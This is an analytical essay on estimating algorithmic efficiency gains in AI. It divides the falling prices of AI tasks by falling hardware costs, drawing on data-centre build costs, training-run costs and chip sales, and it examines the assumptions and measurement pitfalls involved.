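# Falling hardware costs, faster-falling AI prices, and what the gap says about algorithmic efficiency

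## How the argument works

The price of using artificial intelligence falls much faster than the price of the computers that run it. In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated that the price of reaching a given score on several standard tests fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown more slowly, by about 49% a year since 2023, according to *Chip performance per dollar* by the research group Epoch AI.

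Cheaper chips therefore explain only a small part of the fall. The leading explanation for the rest is that AI companies have learned to get equally good answers from less calculation, through better models, better training and better software for running them. Forecasters call this an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. They can seldom observe it directly, because companies rarely publish how much calculation their models need, but AI prices are public. So forecasters divide the factor by which AI prices fall each year by the factor by which hardware prices fall, and treat the result as the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

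### Training, inference and tokens

A language model is a program that reads and writes text, and it costs money at two stages. During training, a company feeds the model enormous quantities of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the text well. During inference, the finished model answers users' questions, and every answer takes further calculation. Engineers call the amount of calculation compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers.

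Models process text in short pieces called tokens, with one or two to an average word, and companies usually sell inference by the million tokens. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses a common approximation for the computation involved. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, and inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token sold. Dividing the total FLOP by the number a dollar buys gives the cost. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 quadrillion FLOP to generate a million tokens. If a dollar buys 100 quadrillion FLOP, those tokens cost about 20 cents to produce.

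Most companies pay for chips by the hour, not by the FLOP. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) therefore multiplies the chip time each token takes by an hourly rent, which is $2 per chip in its example.

To compare prices across years, researchers also have to hold the quality of the answers constant. They do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score every model. The fixed-performance price at a given date is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a chosen score. The model that sets this price changes over time, often to a newer and smaller one, and capturing such changes is part of the measure's purpose.

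### Two identities

The hardware side of the argument starts from what companies spend on data centres:

*build cost = hardware price per unit of compute × computing capacity*

Build cost equals the hardware price times capacity. The number by which the hardware price is multiplied each year (its annual factor) therefore equals the annual factor of build cost divided by the annual factor of capacity.

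Some invented round numbers show how this works. Last year companies spent $10 billion on data centres and got 100 units of capacity, at $100 million a unit. This year they spend $20 billion and get 250 units, at $80 million a unit. Cost has doubled, capacity has grown 2.5×, and 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8, so a unit of compute costs 0.8 of last year's price. (The real growth rates for leading machines in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), 1.9× for hardware cost and 2.5× for performance, are not far off.)

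The identity is true by definition because it only restates what an average price is, but the measurements that go into it can be disputed. Cost and capacity have to cover the same machines over the same period. If the cost includes land and buildings, the result is the price of housed and powered capacity, which does not necessarily move with the price of chips.

On the AI side, the identity has one more term:

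*price of a task = compute the task needs × cost per unit of compute × markup*

The markup is the ratio of the price charged to the cost of serving the model. The fall in the price of a task is the product of the falls in the compute needed, the cost of compute and the markup. Suppose the price of a task falls 10× over a year, from $100 to $10, while hardware falls to 0.8 of its old price. Cheaper hardware accounts for a fall of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25×. If the markup has not changed, the compute needed for the task must have fallen by 10 ÷ 1.25 = 8×.

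That 8× is a residual, the part of the price fall that remains after the known causes are removed, so calculating it doesn't require observing any new algorithms. Economists measure technological progress in whole economies in much the same way. Using a method that Robert Solow helped to introduce, they add up the growth in capital and labour and attribute the remaining growth to technology. Any error in the numbers used to calculate a residual carries over into the result. If hardware prices had halved in the example, the same 10× fall would have left 5×. If AI prices had fallen only 5×, the original hardware figure would have left 4×.

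### Percentages, factors and shares

Hardware studies usually report gains in performance per dollar, but the argument depends on falls in price, which are different percentages. If a dollar buys 30% more computing than a year ago, a unit of compute costs 1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77 of its old price, a fall of 23%. A 30% fall in price would mean that a dollar bought 43% more.

Gundlach and colleagues ran into this problem. To remove hardware progress from their results, they multiplied each yearly reduction in AI prices by 0.70, reasoning that hardware costs drop 30% a year. But their estimate came from Epoch AI's *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year* (2024), and a 30% gain in performance per dollar calls for a multiplier of 0.77. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the correction raises their residual for open-weight models (models whose parameters are published,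 so any company can run them) from 3.2× to about 3.5× a year. This change is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since their 90% interval for the 3.2× runs from 1.5× to 6.8×, but the same error matters more when gains in performance per dollar are larger.

Annual factors avoid the problem because you can multiply and divide them directly. The table gives the price at the end of a year for something that cost $100 at the start.

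| Price falls by a factor of | Price after a year | Percentage fall | Natural logarithm of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $80.00 | 20% | 0.22 |
| 1.3 | $76.92 | 23% | 0.26 |
| 2 | $50.00 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 8 | $12.50 | 87.5% | 2.08 |
| 10 | $10.00 | 90% | 2.30 |

Percentages also make large falls look similar, since an 8× fall is 87.5% and a 10× fall is 90%. The annual factor for a fall over n years is the nth root of the total factor, not the total divided by n. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, a post for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that one modest level of performance had become 1,000 times cheaper in three years, which is 10× a year (10 × 10 × 10), not 333×. Some sources use doubling times or orders of magnitude (powers of ten), which give the same information in other units. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), for example, also gives growth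 of 2.5× a year as a doubling every nine months and as 0.40 orders of magnitude a year.

The share of a price fall attributed to hardware depends on which saving is counted first. In the invented example, the price drops by $90. If the hardware saving is counted first, it takes the price from $100 to $80, so hardware appears to account for $20 of the $90, or 22%. If the algorithmic saving is counted first, it takes the price from $100 to $12.50, and cheaper hardware then removes only another $2.50, or 3% of the drop. Neither order is the right one, because both savings happened together.

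Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they give hardware and algorithms shares that don't depend on which comes first. The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.22 and the logarithm of 8 is 2.08, which add up to 2.30, the logarithm of 10. Hardware's share is 0.22 ÷ 2.30, or just under 10%, and algorithms get the other 90%. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment on how much faster people complete professional tasks with newer AI models, makes a similar split, attributing about 56% of the time saved to greater training compute and 44% to a remainder. That remainder includes model design and software, but also the users' own learning, which few people would count as algorithmic progress.

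### What has to hold

The markup drops out of the calculation only if it stays constant. Its level doesn't matter, because a company that charges three times its costs in both years lowers its price in proportion to its costs. But if the markup in the example fell from 4 to 2 during the year, that would account for a factor of 2 in the 8×, and the compute needed for the task would have fallen only 4×. Appenzeller names competition among the companies that host open-weight models as one cause of falling prices. To limit the problem, Gundlach and colleagues take their algorithmic estimate from open-weight models, where rivals can undercut anyone who charges much more than the hardware costs. Erdil's comparison gives this approach some support, since hosting companies appeared to charge less than twice the rent of the chips for two of Meta's Llama 3 models. Shrinking markups also cannot lower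 prices indefinitely. A fall in the markup from 4 to 1 over three years would lower prices by a factor of only about 1.6 a year, and a company can sell below cost only for a while.

The argument also holds only if the answers are equally good at both dates, and a benchmark score is only partial evidence of that. Appenzeller warned that developers can train a model on the test, by accident or on purpose. A cheap new model may then match an expensive old one on the benchmark but do worse on other tasks, so some of the apparent saving would come from lower quality.

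The task also has to stay the same, and comparing prices per token doesn't ensure that, because many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls 10× but the model uses four times as many tokens, the price of the task falls only 2.5×. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used the price of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for the number of tokens used.

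The hardware price should also match what the companies serving the models pay, but the published series only approximate this. Epoch AI's chip figures use purchase prices and the peak speeds on specification sheets, and they cover chips sold in a given quarter, while a data centre also holds older ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) likewise leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. These omissions don't matter if the omitted costs fall as fast as the included ones, but if they fall more slowly, the hardware series overstates the saving and the residual comes out too small.

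How busy the chips are may matter more than any of these factors. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), inference on the same hardware cost 17.5 times as much at one request per second as at full load. A service that attracts more users can therefore cut its cost per answer substantially without new chips or better algorithms, yet the whole saving would show up in the division as algorithmic progress. The argument depends on steady use of the hardware, an unstated assumption that may not be safe for an industry whose traffic has grown so quickly.

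The definition of a unit of compute can also vary. A chip can do more operations per second if each number takes fewer bits, and Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* describes developers moving towards these coarser formats. Appenzeller put the gain from switching from 16 bits to 4 at fourfold or more. If an analyst counts every operation equally, this gain makes the hardware look cheaper. Epoch AI's chip series instead multiplies operations by their width in bits, so four times as many operations at a quarter of the width leave the chip's rating unchanged, and the fourfold gain goes into the residual. Both conventions are defensible, but an analyst who mixes them will count the gain twice or leave it out.

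### Why forecasters want the number

AI systems improve partly because companies spend more on them and partly because researchers find better methods. Capital and electricity limit how much companies can spend, while a good idea costs little to reuse and can spread to competitors with far smaller budgets. Forecasting models therefore often treat spending and methods separately. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, for instance, lets the user set investment, hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress one by one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which considers the case where compute growth slows, also calculates the rate of algorithmic progress by subtraction, as the improvement that compute growth doesn't explain.

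Gains from better algorithms are harder to separate from gains from higher spending than the models suggest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that some methods bring larger savings in larger training runs, so part of the measured gain from better algorithms may appear only because spending has grown. A freeze in budgets could therefore slow both kinds of gain.

The assumed growth rate of algorithmic efficiency can still change a forecast's conclusion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when AI systems that help with AI research would keep speeding up their own progress without any growth in staff or computing power. Assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, they calculate that this happens if a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities makes research at least 15% more productive.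 Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%, which is too low. But if efficiency grew 10× a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's essay, the same formula with everything else unchanged would put the threshold at about 7%, and the estimated effect would exceed it.

The formula measures training efficiency, or how much compute it takes to create a model of a given ability. Prices reflect the efficiency of inference, and a company can trade one for the other. If it halves the size of a model, trains it on four times as much text and gets the same scores, then by Hao and Merrill's approximation the training compute doubles and the compute per token halves. The price of an answer can then fall by half, and that drop will be included in the residual as if it came from better ideas, even though the company achieved it by spending more on training. Appenzeller gives heavier training of this sort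 as a major reason why a model with 1 billion parameters could outperform one with 175 billion from three years before. Anyone who uses a growth rate from AI prices in a forecast about training has to assume that the two kinds of efficiency improve at a similar pace.

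## Data-centre build costs set against computing capacity

The identity for build costs combines two growth rates, one for spending and one for the capacity it buys, to show how fast hardware gets cheaper. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, estimates both using data on about 500 machines that started running between 2019 and early 2025. To be included, a machine had to hold AI chips on a single campus and reach at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine of its day. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The researchers fitted their trends to the 57 machines that ranked in the top ten when they came online.

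The capacity of these leading machines grew 2.5× a year (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7). Each year, companies used 1.6× as many chips, and each chip was 1.6× as fast. Hardware cost grew 1.9× a year (1.8 to 2.1). Since 1.9 ÷ 2.5 = 0.76, a unit of computing capacity cost about 24% less each year. These costs are in 2025 dollars, so the fall would be smaller without the inflation adjustment.

The paper's projection for 2030 extends the same growth rates, so it can check the arithmetic but adds no new evidence. The leading machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 Nvidia H100-class chips and about $7 billion of hardware, or $35,000 per H100-equivalent (the capacity of one H100). The projected leader for June 2030 has the capacity of 20 million H100s and costs $200 billion, or $10,000 per H100-equivalent. That is a fall of 21% a year, which differs from the earlier 24% because of rounding.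 If Colossus's capacity grew 2.5× a year, it would reach almost 25 million H100-equivalents by June 2030, and the fall would be 24% a year.

Comparing individual record holders gives a less clear result. Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led in 2019. It cost about $200 million and had the capacity of about 3,500 H100s, which works out to $57,000 per H100-equivalent. The fall from there to Colossus's $35,000 is only 8% a year. Summit may have been unusually cheap, since one trade report suggests that Oak Ridge got close to 50% off its chips. If the whole machine had cost twice as much, the fall would have been 19% a year. A single buyer's discount has much less effect on a trend fitted to 57 machines.

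### Dividing two trends or fitting one

Dividing one fitted trend by another is also imprecise, and electricity is the clearest example. Computing capacity in the leading machines grew 2.5× a year and their power needs grew 2.0×, so dividing the two gives 1.25, or 25% more computing per watt each year. But when Pilz and colleagues calculated each machine's efficiency and fitted a trend to those figures, they got 1.34, or 34% more.

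Rounding explains part of the gap, because dividing the unrounded rates, 2.54 by 1.95, gives 1.30. The rest probably comes from missing data. If both trends covered the same machines, dividing them would give the same answer as fitting the ratio directly. But some machines have a known capacity and no known power or cost. China's Sunway OceanLight ranked in the top ten, for example, but the paper lists neither its power nor its cost.

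The same problem affects cost. By the direct estimate, computing per dollar grows 1.36× a year, so the price of computing falls 26% a year. The table compares the two methods for different groups of machines and number formats.

| Machines and number format | Capacity growth | Hardware cost growth | Yearly price fall, by division | Yearly price fall, direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten, 16-bit | 2.54× | 1.92× | 24% | 26% |
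| Top ten, 8-bit (from July 2021) | 2.60× | 1.99× | 23% | 27% |
| Top ten, fastest available format | 2.55× | 1.76× | 31% | 34% |
| Leading company-owned machines, 16-bit | 2.69× | 2.06× | 23% | 25% |

Where a direct estimate exists, it is better than dividing one trend by the other, partly because its margin of error is smaller. Its 90% interval is a fall of 22% to 30%. Dividing the two trends as if their errors were unrelated would give a wider range, about 15% to 33%, because it ignores that a machine that is unusually large for its date is usually unusually expensive too. These two deviations largely cancel in the ratio.

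The choice of number format affects the result more than the choice of method. The third row uses each chip's speed in its fastest format, so newer chips are rated on 8-bit numbers, which older ones couldn't handle. The 34% figure therefore includes the move to less precise numbers as a hardware gain.

### Where the cost figures come from

Pilz and colleagues found reported costs for only some of the machines, mostly those in the public sector. For the others, they multiplied the chip's last known price before the machine opened by the number of chips. They then multiplied by 1.64 for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for the network between servers and by 0.85 for a bulk discount. Together these factors put a machine's estimated cost at 1.71 times the list price of its chips.

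According to the paper, the true cost should lie within a factor of about three of its estimate in 90% of cases. Even reported costs can differ by that much. The paper gives the cost of Frontier, Summit's successor at Oak Ridge, as $600 million, while an Epoch AI article about the same trend gives its reported cost as $200 million.

An error that affects every machine equally doesn't change the growth rate. If all buyers got 30% off instead of 15%, for example, every estimate would drop by the same proportion. But if discounts had risen from 15% to 30% over six years, the real price of capacity would have fallen by about 29% a year instead of 26%.

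When a machine's cost is estimated with this formula, the number of chips appears in both capacity and cost, so it cancels when capacity is divided by cost. The result is the speed of one chip divided by 1.71 times its list price. Much of the apparent evidence from build costs is therefore evidence from chip prices, weighted towards the chips used in the largest machines. This estimate is not independent of one based directly on chip prices, so agreement between the two would only help confirm the arithmetic.

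### The cost of training runs

The same division works for training runs if the compute used in a run replaces the capacity a company installs. According to Epoch AI's trends for November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5× a year. The cost of a unit of training compute therefore fell by 30% a year (3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.70).

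This figure is close to the one for supercomputers, but it is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for the growth in compute, and that range alone would put the price fall between about 12% and 42% a year. Epoch gives no interval for the growth in costs.

Older estimates show costs growing more slowly. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Pilz and colleagues quote earlier work in which compute grew 4.2× a year between 2018 and 2024, a closer match to the years of the cost trend. Dividing cost growth by this figure suggests that the price of compute fell 43% a year. The newer 5× estimate of compute growth would give a fall of 52%, but it covers different years from the cost trend.

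Even the 43% depends heavily on Google, which trains its models on TPUs, chips it designs itself and doesn't sell. Cottier and colleagues therefore had to estimate what the chips cost to make. When they left out the models that relied on these estimates, cost growth rose to about 3× a year. If compute for the remaining models also grew 4.2× a year, the price fell 29% a year.

The estimated rate of decline also depends on which individual models are compared. Epoch AI lists the training compute and cost of several dozen models, in 2023 dollars. Per trillion trillion (10²⁴) FLOP, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $6.5 million in 2020, its GPT-4 cost $1.9 million in 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 cost $1 million in 2025. The cost fell by 31% a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. But Google's PaLM already cost only $1.2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, so comparing PaLM with Grok 4 shows hardly any progress in three years.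 Epoch also rounds most of the training costs to one significant digit, so GPT-3's listed total of $2 million could easily be a quarter higher or lower.

A training run costs much less than the machines it uses, because a company can reuse the chips afterwards. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but they charged only $40 million to the training run, including electricity. They assumed that a chip keeps 72% of its value after a year and charged each run for the value its chips lost during the run.

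They based that rate of depreciation on an earlier estimate of how quickly chips improve per dollar, so the cost figures already include an assumption about falling hardware prices. This assumption has little effect on the trend, because a different rate would raise or lower the cost of all runs by nearly the same proportion. The growth rate would change only if companies began training on noticeably newer or older chips than before. The authors found similar growth when they varied the depreciation rate within reasonable limits.

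A bigger difficulty is that training costs also depend on how well a company uses its chips. No training run reaches the chips' theoretical top speed, and Pilz and colleagues assume an average of 40% of that speed. If better software raised the average to 50%, the same chips would do a quarter more calculation for the same money, and the cost per FLOP would fall by 20% with no change in hardware prices. Treating the whole 30% yearly fall as cheaper hardware could therefore wrongly remove some software progress from the residual. Longer training runs don't cause this problem, because they raise compute and cost together.

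### The newest data centres

Capacity has grown faster since the supercomputer study ended. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year. Colossus was the largest in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Meta's Prometheus site reached 760,000 in May 2026, and the largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million.

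Epoch's database also gives an estimated capital cost for each site, but repeating the division with these newer numbers would not measure prices. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts use satellite images, building permits and company statements to estimate a site's IT power, which is the electrical power available to its computing equipment. They then multiply it by $38 billion per gigawatt (a billion watts), made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility connections. Epoch applies the same figure to every site, whatever its chips or opening date.

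Write *C* for a site's computing capacity, *P* for its IT power and *k* for the $38 billion per gigawatt. Then:

*site cost = k × P*

*computing per dollar = C ÷ (k × P) = (1 ÷ k) × (C ÷ P)*

Because *k* is constant, computing per dollar grows at the same rate as computing per watt, and the series would not change even if Nvidia doubled all its prices.

For most sites the problem goes a step further, because Epoch doesn't know exactly which chips are inside. It infers the likely type from estimates of which chips the owner has bought, and then works out how many of them the available power can support. If each chip has speed *s* and needs power *p*, including its share of the server and other equipment, then:

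*C = (P ÷ p) × s*

*computing per dollar = s ÷ (k × p)*

The site's power also cancels out, leaving only a chip's specification, fixed allowances for the equipment around it, and the constant. The satellite images and permits therefore can't show what a unit of computing capacity costs, though they are very useful for estimating how much capacity exists. The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity.

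Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, illustrates the formula. Epoch AI lists it at 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs. For large cloud companies, Epoch normally assumes that total power is 1.2 times IT power, which would give the site about 0.92 gigawatts of IT power. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the cost comes to about $35 billion.

This is easy to miss because the division gives a believable number. Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the best AI chips did about 40% more calculation per watt each year, in a comparison that predates Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If the cost per watt stays constant, a 40% gain means the price of computing falls 29% a year. This figure is the energy-efficiency trend expressed in dollars, but it is so close to the estimates from supercomputers and training runs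 that it could be mistaken for a third confirmation.

### Is the cost per watt really flat?

Epoch uses one constant on the grounds that computing hardware makes up about two thirds of a site's capital cost and the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. If that is right, efficiency gains are a reasonable proxy for falls in price. Testing this requires data that measure cost and power independently.

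The supercomputer data support the claim on average. Between 2019 and 2025, hardware cost grew 1.92× a year and power 1.95×, so the cost per watt fell by less than 2% a year. Both figures come mostly from multiplying chip counts by fixed allowances, so they largely compare chips' list prices with their rated power, which is the right comparison here.

The claim also roughly holds for Blackwell chips. Colossus, which uses older chips, cost about $23 billion per gigawatt of total power. Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset includes two planned systems that would use Blackwell chips, one for Oracle and one in Atlanta for Microsoft and OpenAI. Their estimated hardware costs are about $25 billion and $19 billion per gigawatt, on either side of the Colossus figure. The hardware cost per H100-equivalent, by contrast, drops from $35,000 to around $20,000.

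Earlier chips fit the claim less well. According to Epoch AI, the release price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose sixfold, from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022. For the price per watt to stay flat, power per chip would have had to rise sixfold too. In the supercomputer data, power per chip grew by about 22% a year, or 3.3× over six years. If the flagship chips followed that rate, their price per watt nearly doubled.

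Recent chip sales, however, suggest a slight fall in cost per watt. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. If energy efficiency has grown by 40% a year, as Rahman estimates, then cost per watt has fallen by about 6% a year, with a range from a 16% fall to a 3% rise. The comparison is rough because the efficiency trend covers earlier chips.

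Epoch uses a flat cost per watt to estimate what a particular data centre cost, and on this evidence that seems reasonable. But it's a poor way to measure yearly price changes. If the true cost per watt rose by 10% a year, the 29% fall would be 21%, and if it dropped by 10% a year, the fall would be 36%.

### Adding buildings, power and financing

The estimates based on supercomputers cover only computing hardware, but a company that runs AI models also has to pay for buildings, electricity and capital. Including these costs raises the estimated price of computing at any given date but has much less effect on how fast that price falls.

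Pilz and colleagues estimate that a data-centre facility costs about $10 billion per gigawatt. Colossus needs about 300 megawatts, so its facility adds $3 billion to the $7 billion of hardware and raises the cost per H100-equivalent from $35,000 to $50,000. For the machine projected for 2030, the facility adds $90 billion to the $200 billion of hardware. The increase is a little over 40% in both cases, so including the facility barely changes the yearly fall in cost per H100-equivalent.

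The costs of buildings, cooling and electricity grow roughly in line with power, and so does the cost of chips as long as their cost per watt is steady. When machines do 34% more calculation per watt, each unit of computing needs about a quarter less power, so each of these costs also falls by about a quarter per unit.

Including financing means converting the purchase price into a yearly cost. Epoch AI has done this for a typical 1-gigawatt site owned by a large US cloud company, with Nvidia GB200 servers from the Blackwell generation. Its model multiplies each purchase price by a capital recovery factor, the share of the price that the owner must earn back each year to recover the investment plus a return. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for facilities, which last longer. The total is $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion for the site.

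Applying the two factors to the figures in Epoch's database turns $26 billion of computing hardware into about $6.2 billion a year and the $12 billion facility into about $1.6 billion a year. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion, assuming 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of capacity and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads. That leaves only about $0.1 billion of that total for staff, maintenance, water and other costs.

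Computing hardware therefore makes up nearly three quarters of the yearly cost, which limits how much the other costs can change the trend. If the hardware for a unit of computing got 26% cheaper each year while building and electricity costs per watt rose by 10% a year, the full cost of a unit of computing would still fall by about 24% a year.

An earlier version of Epoch's model, based on H100 servers, had a yearly cost of $10.8 million per megawatt. The newer figure is 21% lower, but the difference can't be attributed to the chips alone, because Epoch also changed the size of the site from 100 megawatts to 1 gigawatt and updated several other inputs.

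How long the chips last affects a data centre's annual cost much more than the price of electricity does. In Epoch's model, the site costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years, but $7 billion if it lasts seven. A company that shortened its replacement cycle from seven years to three would cancel about two years of price falls at 26% a year. Build costs would not show this, because they include what companies pay for capacity but not how long they keep it.

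## What buyers pay for chips

The build-cost estimate of a 24% yearly price fall covers only the largest machines and stops in early 2025, while sales data cover most of the market through the end of 2025. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI estimated the number of each AI chip sold, the price companies paid for it and its speed. The series includes 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon.

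Epoch adds up the performance of all the chips sold in a quarter and divides it by the money spent on them:

*performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units of chip i) ÷ Σ (price of chip i × units of chip i)*

Σ is the sum over all 24 chips. The result is an average weighted by spending, so a very cheap chip that few companies buy barely changes it. For example, if buyers spend $9 billion on a chip that delivers 1 unit of performance per dollar and $1 billion on one that delivers 3, the average is 1.2.

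Performance per dollar grew at a trend rate of 49% a year over the twelve quarters (90% interval 36% to 66%), so the price of a unit of compute fell 33% a year (26% to 40%). These figures are in constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, performance per dollar grew 45% a year and the price fell 31%. AI companies quote their prices in current dollars, so the 45% rate is the better one to use when dividing hardware gains out of the fall in AI prices, though the choice makes little difference. If AI prices fall 10× in a year, the residual is 6.9× instead of 6.7×.

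### Flat until mid-2024, then a jump

The price of compute didn't fall by a steady 33% a year. The averages below are calculated from Epoch's quarterly figures, with the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. Blackwell is the Nvidia chip generation after the H100.

| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Share spent on Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
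| Q4 2023 | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only about 6% a year. Most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200, and Epoch puts their price at $30,000 in 2023 and only slightly less, $28,000, in 2024. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with US export rules, also held the average down because it delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. Without the H20, growth would have been about twice as fast.

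Then buyers switched to Blackwell, and average performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. By the end of 2025 the switch was nearly complete, and the average rose only about 2% in the last quarter. Another flat stretch may follow until a new generation sells in volume, but Epoch's sales estimates for 2026 are still too incomplete to check this.

A smooth yearly rate can therefore mislead over short periods. Suppose AI prices fall 5× every year. Dividing by the smooth hardware rate of 1.49× gives a steady residual of 3.4×, but dividing by the actual hardware gains gives 4.7× before mid-2024 and about 2.5× in the year of the jump. Using the actual gains is still approximate, because companies need time to install the chips they buy and AI prices may respond months later.

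The jump also explains most of the gap between the sales data and the build costs. If the sales trend stops in the first quarter of 2025, about where the supercomputer data end, performance per dollar grows 29% a year and the price falls 23%, almost the same as the 24% from build costs. The match is partly luck, because the supercomputer trend starts in 2019, but it suggests that the two estimates differ mainly because they cover different dates.

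### The older estimate of 30% a year

Gundlach and colleagues took their hardware figure from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024), which compared leading data-centre chips by release date. To include the hardware around each chip, Epoch AI divided the launch price of an eight-chip server by eight. It counted each chip once, regardless of how many units were sold.

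Other estimates for similar chips are higher. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that performance per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic grew 41% a year across Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. They say their estimate is higher than Epoch's partly because they left out the many seldom-used devices in Epoch's data. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Epoch's own hardware dataset and found that the price of 16-bit computing speed fell 30% a year, which means speed per dollar grew 43% a year. An older Epoch AI analysis, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 39% a year.

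The dates and the weighting probably explain most of the difference between 30% and 49%. The older estimate came out in October 2024, just as Blackwell chips were starting to sell. The newer one gives those chips most of the weight in its final year.

The two estimates also adjust for inflation differently. The older one uses a producer price index for the data industry, and the newer one uses consumer prices. Our World in Data also uses consumer prices for its chip series, because no index covers AI goods specifically and consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought. The choice of index is unlikely to matter much, since removing the adjustment lowers the newer estimate by only four percentage points.

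### Fewer bits per number

Number formats affect the estimates more. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that halving the bits in each number usually doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia added built-in support for 4-bit numbers with Blackwell.

Suppose a new chip has the same price and 16-bit speed as an old one but can also do 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast, so an answer that cost 4 cents now costs 1 cent. An analyst who counts all operations equally would attribute the whole fourfold drop to hardware, while one who counts only 16-bit operations would see no hardware improvement and attribute the drop to the residual.

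The saving from 4-bit numbers needs both hardware and algorithms. The chip must have 4-bit circuits, and developers must find ways to keep a model accurate with such coarse numbers. For forecasting, it matters more that the gain will soon run out, because the number of bits can be halved only twice more, to 2 and then to 1.

Del Sozzo and colleagues make this point against "Huang's law", the claim, named after Nvidia's chief executive, that AI chips became 1,000 times faster between 2016 and 2024. That figure comes from comparing 16-bit speed in 2016 with 4-bit speed in 2024. About 4× of the gain comes from using shorter numbers, and another 2× comes from a feature that skips some calculations involving zeros. Without these two changes, chips became about 130 times faster, or 84% a year instead of 138%.

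The choice of number format also affects price trends. Zheng and colleagues found that the price of computing speed falls 30% a year if every chip is rated at 16-bit, and 41% a year if each is rated in the shortest format it supports. Those declines are factors of 1.43 and 1.69 a year. Dividing a 10× yearly fall in AI prices by them leaves residuals of 7.0× and 5.9×.

Epoch's sales series weights operations by their width in bits, a measure called Total Processing Performance. US export rules use the same measure and take the highest value a chip reaches in any number format. The weighting cancels the gain from shorter numbers only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed.

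Nvidia's B300 chip is an exception to this pattern. It can do 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, 3.1 times as many. Its rating is therefore 36,000 in 8-bit arithmetic and 56,000 in 4-bit.

Epoch appears to use the 4-bit speed for the GB300, a product built around the same chip. It puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which is closer to the ratio based on the 4-bit rating (about 184) than the one based on the 8-bit rating (118). Using the 8-bit rating for the GB300 would lower the trend in the sales series from 49% a year to about 40%. A company that still runs its models in 8 bits gets only the smaller gain.

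### Peak speed and memory

All of these estimates use the peak speeds on specification sheets. Inference often runs well below these speeds because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them.

For example, a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A chip that reads 2,000 gigabytes a second can read the whole model 100 times a second, so it can generate at most 100 tokens a second for a single user, however fast it calculates. If a new chip costs twice as much, calculates three times as fast and reads memory 1.5 times as fast, its peak performance per dollar is 50% higher, but each token for that user costs a third more.

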